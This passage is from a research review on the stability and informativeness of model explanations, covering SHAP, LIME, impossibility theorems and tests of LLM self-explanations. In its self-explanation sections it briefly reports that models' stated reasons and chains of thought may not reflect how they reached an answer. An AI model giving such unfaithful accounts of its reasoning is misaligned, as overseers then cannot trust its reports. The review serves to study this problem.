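Ju and colleagues then replaced words in each review with similar ones, keeping the review's meaning and label, and searched for near-copies in which the model selected words as different as possible from those it selected in the original. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the reviews had a near-copy for which the model relied on an entirely different set of words, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% changed, the figure was 50.5%. Faithful explanations for a review and such a near-copy would have to be completely different.

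These percentages come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they do not measure how often ordinary rewording has this effect. Still, they show that unstable explanations are weak evidence against an explanation method unless somebody has ruled out a change in the model.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) puts the two sources of change into one inequality. If an input moves by a distance δ, the explanation moves by at most

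L_E · L · δ

where *L* limits how fast the model's output changes with the input and *L_E* limits how fast the explanation changes with the output. Some combinations of model and explainer reach this limit exactly, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions. Because the factors multiply, even a well-behaved explainer can produce very different explanations when the model is steep. The inequality treats an explanation as a function of the model's output for one input, however, whereas LIME and SHAP also use its outputs for many altered copies.

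*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a limit for two methods that do use altered copies, one of them a version of LIME for continuous inputs. Their explanations change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where *G* is the model's steepest slope and σ is how widely the copies spread around the original. Doubling the spread halves the limit, but the explanation then covers a larger neighbourhood and is less specific to the particular case.

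### When the explainer itself is unstable

An explainer is most clearly unstable when it gives different explanations of the same output from the same model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested for this using tables of data about people, such as loan applicants. The model needs a value in every column, so SHAP cannot delete a person's income or age. Instead, it substitutes values from a sample of other people, and a different sample can produce different scores.

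In one example, a model rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main factors. Another run on the same applicant and model lists savings, the current account and credit history.

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per person, each time with a sample of 100 other people, and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top factor differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. The problem was much smaller on two other datasets, where the usual top factor ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. The results probably differ because small fluctuations reorder factors whose scores are close together. Such changes barely affect the usual measure of distance between two lists of scores, but an applicant who reads only the top reasons will notice them.

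Explanations could vary between runs even when the model's prediction was confident. Replacing the random background sample with a fixed summary of the data greatly reduced this variation, but the resulting explanation could be far from the one SHAP gave with all the training data as background. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three factors differed from that reference by more than the chosen threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. This happens because SHAP's scores depend on the people it compares the applicant with, and using the summary changes that comparison.

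The study uses tabular data rather than conversations, and some of the variation may come from a second random step in SHAP that the researchers could not fully control. The study's main recommendation, to run the explainer several times and report the spread, applies to any method that samples. Leave-one-out has no random step of its own, so repeating it on a model with fixed outputs gives identical scores.

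### Chance in replies and in training

Random word choice can make an agent appear to treat customers differently. If an agent grants a certain refund request in 70% of runs, two identical requests will get opposite decisions with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A single pair of replies is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, and an auditor has to compare groups of replies, as Rauba and colleagues do.

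Training also involves chance. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned the same language model 200 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which controlled the order of the examples, the starting weights of the final layer and the parts of the network that training temporarily switched off. They kept 100 models with equivalent accuracy and explained only texts that all the models labelled the same way. Their explanation method has no random step, so any difference between explanations of the same text came from the models.

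For each text, a model's agreement score was the correlation between its explanation and the average explanation from the other models. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The first task was to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James", and all the models sorted every sentence correctly. Their explanations also agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the weight on the name.

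The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still made no errors, but agreement for that class fell to about 0.7. The explanation method can score only words that are in the text, and no word in those sentences was the reason for the label. Candidate A's explanation has the same limitation, since it could not score the absence of a gap.

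Agreement also differed between two more realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics use more distinctive words. All these models were small classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to a large conversational agent, but the practical consequence probably does. After a developer retrains an agent, an explanation of the old version's reply may not fit the new version, even if the reply is the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an open question whether an attribution should be a single set of scores or a distribution that reflects this uncertainty.

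### Methods that measure different things

Candidate B's scores show how two correct methods can disagree. LIME can produce either result, depending on how it weights the altered copies. If it weights all eight versions of B's text equally and can use all three parts, it gives experience a score of +0.2, the same as its Shapley value. As more of the weight goes to copies close to the original, the score approaches −0.1, the leave-one-out score. A setting that most users never see can therefore determine whether experience appears to have helped or harmed B.

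In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often six explanation methods disagreed. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input and require access to the model's internals. In one test, a neural network sorted news sentences by topic. For each sentence, the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence.

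One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of those 11 places in which two methods put the same word. It was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The test is strict because two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, and two methods could choose the same 11 words in a different order and score zero. Some pairs agreed more on the looser measure, which ignores order. Two gradient methods shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely even on ranking for images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

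Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Picking the explanation method that scores best on a test may not help, because the test's design is also a choice. Ju and colleagues compared three methods by changing the words each ranked highest and measuring the effect on the model. Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words. When the test replaced them with likely alternatives, a method that uses replacements scored best. The third method scored best on a test the researchers designed around its own way of blanking out words.

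Counterfactuals can also disagree with importance scores, because changing a high-scoring part of the input may not reverse the decision. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports little overlap between high-scoring parts and those whose change would reverse the decision for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and more for Claude-4.6.

Some disagreement comes from flaws in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for built-in preferences for certain words or positions, partly by using artificial sequences of full stops and commas. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more. This produces a different model, so the agreement is not evidence of why the original model produced its outputs.

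### Stability in larger language models

Most of these experiments used small models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of language model, encoders and decoders. Encoders, such as BERT, turn a whole text into numbers from which a final layer picks a label. Decoders predict the next word, and most conversational agents run on them.

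The researchers took 200 texts from each of three collections: short film comments, news items and full film reviews. They altered every text in 18 ways, using typing errors, synonyms, missing or shuffled words, and translation into German and back. For each of 64,800 pairs of original and altered text, they used leave-one-out to find the most important word in both texts and checked whether it differed. The table gives the share of pairs in which it did.

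| Model | Weights | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders, and the largest decoder was the most stable. The last column shows that changes of label do not explain the gap. The researchers also switched off random word choice, so the differences reflect how each model responded to the altered text rather than noise from the explainer.

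How often the top word changed depended heavily on how the text was altered. When words were missing, it changed in 83.4% of cases for encoders and 19.8% for decoders, though some of those changes were unavoidable because the missing word was itself the top word. With synonyms or translation, which keep the meaning, it changed in only 2–3% of cases in both families. By this measure, two texts with the same meaning usually got the same main reason, even from the less stable models.

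The results are encouraging for conversational agents, with some reservations. Every decoder was at least 50 times larger than the encoders, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of design and size. The models chose labels instead of writing replies, and the method used the label probabilities, so it needs more than text-only access. Zhang and colleagues stress that an explanation can be stable and still misleading.

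### Whether stability is worth having

If the model is uneven, a stable explanation may be wrong. An explainer that gave every applicant the same scores as A would be perfectly stable, but its explanation for B would omit the gap penalty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this difficulty themselves. They imagined an image classifier that relies on the main object in every picture but also on background noise in some, and asked whether an explanation should include the noise.

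Their answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to trace an output back to its causes, for example to debug the model, should probably see the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the pictures needs the features the model uses consistently, and may want an explanation that is even more stable than the model. A person checking whether an agent is safe to release belongs to the first group, because they are looking for problems such as an irregular response to a career gap, which smoothing would hide.

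A better requirement is that explanations change when the model's behaviour changes and otherwise stay the same. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes measures by Agarwal and colleagues that come closer to this. They compare the change in an explanation with the change in the input, the model's internal representation of it, or the model's output. Between A and B, the Shapley explanation changes by 0.42 and the score by 0.6, so much of the apparent instability accompanies a real change in the result.

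The output alone is an imperfect guide to a model's reasoning, since Ju and colleagues found models that kept the same label but switched to relying on different words. Examining the model's internal representations might reveal such a switch, but this requires access to them. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist small changes in the input, or only on predictions that the model makes with well-founded confidence. Using only those predictions may make the model's reasoning steadier, but Hwang and colleagues found that it does not guarantee a steady explainer.

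### Who decides that two cases are similar

Every measurement of stability depends on which inputs count as similar, and researchers have defined similarity in very different ways. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used numerical distance, while Ju and colleagues required the same meaning and the same label. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity of SHAP scores over all pairs of texts with the same label. Under that definition, a review that praises the acting and one that praises the music are similar because both are positive. A good model should use different words in each, but doing so would lower its stability score.

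In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that two images are similar only if they look alike and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both. In one example, faint random noise barely changed an image's appearance, but the model misclassified about half of the noisy versions. Slightly stronger noise raised that share to 85%. Comparing explanations across such a change would mostly test the model rather than the explanation method.

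Their definition works well for judging explainers, but it would exclude the cases that concern Wahde and Virgolin. A and B score 0.9 and 0.3, so they would not count as similar, and no one would ask whether the program should have treated them alike. Premise 2 needs a standard of similarity that does not depend on what the model does.

Wahde and Virgolin's standard is what people expect, but expectations differ. An employer who thinks a year out of work is relevant will see nothing odd in the two scores, while one whose policy is to ignore parental leave will consider the candidates equal and the difference in scores a serious fault. Someone therefore has to state which differences should not matter before anyone can count how often an agent treats similar cases differently.

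## What an explanation of one case can prove about other cases

Suppose another company sells a second screening assistant, whose formula has no gap penalty:

score = 0.1 + 0.3·degree + 0.5·experience

Candidate A also scores 0.9 with the second assistant. Deleting parts of A's text has the same effect with both assistants, so leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all attribute 0.3 to the degree and 0.5 to experience in both cases. But candidate B, who mentions a year out of work, scores 0.3 with the original assistant and 0.9 with the second. A recruiter who has only A's score and explanation can't tell which assistant the employer uses, so can't predict B's result.

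An explainer that compared A's text with B's, instead of with an empty text, could tell these two assistants apart. It would assign +0.6 to the absence of a gap in the original assistant and 0 in the second. But a third assistant might penalize something that neither text mentions, such as a foreign address, and this explainer would miss it. Two groups of researchers have proved how general the problem is.

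### Why SHAP may be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

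Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is the same idea. Candidate B's Shapley values of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3 add up to 0.2, which is B's score of 0.3 minus the score of 0.1 for an empty text. B's leave-one-out scores add up to −0.4, so leave-one-out is not complete.

When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, a linear method gives each part the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

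The theorem is about a user who sees an attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, one more year of experience might raise an applicant's score or lower it. The user can follow any rule for choosing, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule picks the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

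specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two figures never add up to more than a coin toss would achieve.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

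An invented example illustrates the main step of the proof. Two models score applicants only by their years of experience. The applicant whose score is being explained has five years. Half of the baseline applicants have one year, and the other half have nine.

| Years of experience | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model Q | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

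Both models give the applicant 0.6, and their outputs average 0.3 across the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of +0.3 in both cases. Yet a sixth year would help the applicant under model P and hurt the applicant under model Q. If model P instead gave 0.8 to everyone with one or nine years, the attribution would change to −0.2, although the model's outputs near five years would stay the same. Adjusting the outputs far from the input can therefore produce any attribution, however the model behaves near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs, because experience keeps the same score when the model ignores the other inputs.

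Because they rely on a baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters. A gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it answers this question reliably. For larger changes, the gradient can also mislead.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the methods fail, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated this for a very simple family of curves, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the curve's slope in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases.

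### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, which might not behave as badly as the theorem allows. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects from credit approval to the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and explained the outputs for 20 test examples.

The first task was to tell from the attribution whether raising a feature would increase the model's output more than lowering it. The second was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, the researchers moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs.

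SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, simpler local methods, including the plain gradient and a version of LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests were hard because each feature was a single pixel, which seldom carries much information about a picture. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to nearby behaviour.

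These results weaken the common inference that a feature with a Shapley value close to zero has no effect, because such a feature can still matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference about the effect of eligibility criteria on the estimated survival benefit.

### When an explanation is informative

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover leave-one-out, anchors or counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, offer a broader framework, which asks what a person learns from an explanation beyond what the output already revealed. It works as follows:

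1. Start with the set *F* of all models that the person considers possible. This set represents background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree.
2. The person learns the output for the input x₀. Keep only the models that give this output, and call the remaining set *F*-predict.
3. The person receives an explanation. Keep only the models in *F*-predict for which the explanation would also be valid, and call this smaller set *F*-explain.
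4. Draw *n* other inputs at random, and compare the lists of outputs that the models in each set can produce for them.

The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, *F*-predict can produce some list that *F*-explain cannot. It is uninformative if the two sets can almost surely produce exactly the same lists. In that case, the explanation rules out nothing the model might have done on the other inputs.

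An explanation of one case can rule out some models without narrowing the possible outputs on the sample. For example, a decision tree gives the same output throughout each region of its inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out trees with a split exactly there, but moving that split very slightly gives a permitted tree with the same outputs on the sample.

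The definition is still easy to meet, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood. Suppose a recruiter knows that the assistant's score depends only on whether a text mentions a degree, experience and a gap. There are eight possible combinations, and A's result gives the score for one. A's leave-one-out explanation gives two more, the scores when either the degree or the experience is removed from A's text. The explanation is therefore informative, but the four combinations that include a gap could still have any scores.

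The table summarizes the main results, all of which assume numerical inputs. "Limited depth" means that the person knows a maximum number of successive splits in the tree.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
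| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

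The negative results hold because, if a model can be arbitrarily complex, someone can alter it in a very small region to produce the required explanation without changing its output for any sampled input. For a gradient, the region is a small ball around x₀. SHAP values at x₀ depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that match x₀ exactly in at least one column. When the columns are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never match x₀ this way, so a sufficiently deep tree can treat the matching inputs separately from the sampled ones.

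Anchors have a similar limitation. If a rule has a precision of 0.95, the model gives another answer for 5% of the inputs that satisfy it, and the rule does not identify which ones. Any finite sample of those inputs could consist entirely of exceptions. The exceptions to candidate A's anchor, "the text mentions experience", were exactly the texts with a gap, like B's. An anchor with a precision of 1 has no exceptions, so it guarantees the result for every input that satisfies it.

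A nearest counterfactual also guarantees that every input closer to x₀ gets the same decision as x₀. Search programs usually cannot prove that they have found the nearest one. The guarantee would also be of little use for text, because if a single edit reverses the decision, the only closer text is the original itself.

### How simple a model has to be

The positive results hold for any depth limit, so a "limited" tree can still be very complex. A tree with ten levels of splits can have up to 1,024 end regions, and one with 50 levels can have more than a quadrillion. For SHAP, the proof that the explanation is informative requires a sample that covers every region. An explanation of the 50-level tree is therefore informative in the formal sense, but nobody could collect a sample that large. Günther and colleagues accept that informativeness is only a minimum requirement. Their framework does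 not measure how much information an explanation contains or describe how a person could extract it.

Adding a guarantee of stability can also make an explanation informative, with a less severe restriction on the class of models. Günther and colleagues call a gradient locally stable if, within a distance *r* of x₀, it changes by at most δ per unit of distance between inputs. A gradient reported with *r* and δ is informative for all smooth functions with a limited slope, but the gradient alone is not. Because the guarantee must hold for every pair of inputs in the neighbourhood, explaining a few hundred neighbours can reveal that an explanation is unstable but cannot prove that it is stable.

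Wahde and Virgolin's first premise is that an explanation of a black-box agent covers only the event it explains. These results show that whether this is true depends on what the recipient already knows about the agent. If the recipient knows that a model is linear, its gradient at one input determines the whole model, but if the model could be any smooth function, the same gradient gives no information about its behaviour on other inputs. For a large conversational agent, nobody has established a useful limit on how fast its behaviour can change from one message to the next. The premise is therefore reasonable for such an agent, although the agent may not be erratic.

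### Many explanations at once

Günther and colleagues proved that, for complex models, any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or ordinary counterfactuals remains uninformative about how the model works in general. The same is true of imperfect anchors that do not overlap. The argument is the same as for a single explanation, but with a small altered region for each explained input. Overlapping anchors are an exception because two imperfect rules can sometimes combine into a perfect one.

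This theorem counts only conclusions that are certain, a strict standard that ordinary testing would also fail. If a model could be a tree of any depth, its outputs for a thousand inputs do not determine its output for the next one, yet testers reasonably learn from them. The theorem therefore does not rule out that many explanations make some models much more probable than others, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave to future research.

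In practice, people often combine local explanations by averaging. They compute SHAP values for many inputs, ignore the plus and minus signs, and drop any feature whose average is close to zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that this can go wrong even when the average is exactly zero. An invented model that scores applicants on a test and an interview, each graded 0, 1 or 2, has this problem:

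| | Interview 0 | Interview 1 | Interview 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 0 | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |
| Test 1 | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| Test 2 | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |

Only four kinds of applicant exist, all equally common, and parentheses mark the combinations that never occur. For an applicant with a test grade of 0 and an interview grade of 1, SHAP starts from the average score of 0.5. Fixing the test grade first lowers the average to 0.4, a contribution of −0.1. Fixing the interview grade first leaves it at 0.5, and then fixing the test grade raises it to 0.6, a contribution of +0.1. The two contributions cancel, so SHAP gives the test a value of zero. The same happens for the other three kinds of applicant. But the test clearly matters, because applicants with an interview grade of 1 score 0.6 with the lowest test grade and 0.4 with the highest.

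The cancellation is possible because SHAP runs the model on combinations that no real applicant has. To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include people with a grade of 0 on both, for whom the test's SHAP value is −0.2. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the feature can safely be dropped. They also proved that a small average SHAP value over the shuffled data means the feature has little influence.

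Local explanations can therefore support a general conclusion when someone chooses the right inputs to explain, but that conclusion is narrow. It identifies columns that the model does not need and shows little about how the model uses the rest. Shuffling also has no obvious equivalent for conversations, because exchanging words between messages mostly produces nonsense.

### One set of rules for the whole model

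A readable imitation of the entire model would be more useful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) build one for language models that judge whether a text is harmful. They first explain individual decisions. For example, one judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A second language model proposes reasons for the decision, such as distressing imagery, and reasons against it, such as the cooking context. LIME finds the words that influenced the judge, and another check by a language model discards any reason that those words do not support.

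A second program then groups similar reasons from many decisions, gives each group a common label and checks that the label follows from the reasons it replaces. It repeats this until a short list of rules remains. Each rule states a reason for a decision and the considerations that the judge tends to override.

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of decisions on which the rules and the judge give the same result. For the judge Granite Guardian, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across seven datasets. For Llama Guard, it was 97% on HarmBench but only 57% on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful could also do well on it. XSTest is more relevant to similar cases, because it includes harmless questions worded like harmful ones. The rules and Granite Guardian gave different results on 26%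 of its prompts.

Read literally, the first premise is too strong, since these rules describe more than one event. But a developer who relied on them would be wrong about some decisions and could not tell from the rules which ones. The judges also choose between fixed labels, and a choice of that kind is much easier to imitate than a conversation.

### Whether real models are regular enough

Both sets of theorems allow models to behave in ways a trained network may never behave. They also mainly concern numerical inputs, and Günther and colleagues leave text and large language models to future work. Applying the results to a conversational agent is therefore an inference.

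The theorems for numerical inputs would not apply to text as they stand, because messages differ by whole words and no one can alter a language model's behaviour in an arbitrarily small region around a message. But the practical difficulty would probably be similar. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP can be informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, and the set of possible messages resembles such a grid. However, their proof uses a sample with inputs in every cell, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, far too many to sample.

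The best reply to the theorems is that real models may be far more regular than the worst case. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in language models. They hid random selections of the words or sentences in an input, recorded how the output changed, and looked for combinations that mattered jointly, as experience and a gap do for the screening assistant. A text of several hundred words has too many possible combinations to check individually, but in the examples they analysed, about 200 were enough to predict the outputs as well as a much larger set did.

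When a group of words mattered jointly, the smaller groups formed by removing one word usually mattered too. Across 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, an average of more than 80% of these smaller groups did. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to search efficiently, by training a set of small decision trees to imitate the model. On selections not used for training, it was roughly 15–25% more faithful than a linear explanation. It still needs many runs, between 4,096 and 16,384 for a 256-word review at the settings the researchers tried.

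This regularity makes it easier to predict what a model will do when other words are missing from the same text, but it does not necessarily extend to a different text. Applying ProxySPEX to candidate A would reveal all four scores that deleting parts of the text can produce, but nothing about the effect of a gap. Predicting B's result would require evidence that the model behaves regularly from one applicant to the next. Zhang and colleagues' finding that synonyms rarely changed the most important word in a text is some evidence of this kind, but it covers only rewordings, and B's text contains a new fact.

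### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. A recruiter who wonders whether a gap would hurt candidate A can add one to the text and see the score fall from 0.9 to 0.3, without needing an attribution. Testers can look for bias in the same way.

For numerical inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. The user tries *n* random values within the range and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than a set threshold. This never produces a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

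1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting an effect. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

The calculation requires knowing *L*, which is again a limit on how fast the model's behaviour can change. Without a known limit, a test that finds an effect is still conclusive, because the user has seen the output change, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the effect might occur at an untested value.

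## Explanations the agent gives of itself

A self-explanation is the set of reasons an agent states for its own output. Unlike a loan-scoring formula, a conversational agent can answer questions, so a recruiter can ask it why candidate A got an interview. The agent might reply that A has a degree and relevant experience, and that a year out of work would have counted against A. If it is true, this answer is more useful than an attribution, because deleting parts of A's text could never reveal the penalty for an employment gap.

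### Before and after the reply

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that when the recruiter asks the agent to explain an answer, the model produces the explanation in a separate computation that takes the answer as part of its input. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. It may instead construct a plausible story from the text. People sometimes do the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices.

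An agent can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. The model predicts its next words partly from this text, so a chain of thought can affect the answer, whereas an explanation given afterwards cannot. But the words still need not describe the computation that produced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

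Asking an agent to explain itself can also change its reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking for reasons affects how accurately models answer.

### Testing a self-explanation by prediction

Nobody has a list of a reply's true causes with which to compare a self-explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test explanations indirectly, on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test works as follows:

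1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient described in the prompt has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, for example about an older patient. It predicts how the original model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The original model answers the similar question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

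The result is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations reduced errors by 34.7% on balance (9.55 of a possible 27.50 percentage points), which is an NSG of 0.347. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that explanations made predictions worse.

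Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on medical diagnoses, employees, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, the similar question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped on average, and NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Among the commercial models, size made no clear difference.

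The gain also depends on which predictor reads the explanation. Predictors tended to expect too much change. When the original model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17–39% of cases without explanations and 12–20% with them. The two strongest predictors made fewer of these errors to begin with and gained about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

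### People as predictors, and different kinds of explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked participants to guess a "robot's" answers to yes-or-no variations of an original question. Both the participants and language models doing the same task guessed more accurately when they could read the robot's explanation. Reasoning written before the answer and explanations given afterwards helped the language models about equally.

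The two kinds differed greatly in a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). The study gave three small models questions about a passage and had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. It also tested attributions from MExGen, worded as statements that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence or word. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

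| Explained model | Chain of thought | Top sentence | Explanation after the answer | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.0 | 16.9 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 9.9 | 2.8 | −1.1 |

An attribution helped more than an explanation the model gave afterwards, provided the attribution identified a whole sentence. Rewriting the attribution in more fluent language added only about 2 points.

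Much of the benefit of the chains of thought probably came from what they revealed about the passage. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average. The best kind of self-explanation depends on the task, however. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users were more informative than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

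### Whether a model knows more about itself

A self-explanation might help only because any sensible reason for an answer would help. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG in both conditions for the three strongest models in each family.

| Explained models | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
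|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were more useful than those written by another model, which Mayne and colleagues regard as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a model having read its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, had an advantage too. The advantage was small, since explanations from a model with no access to the original model's workings kept roughly nine-tenths of the predictive value.

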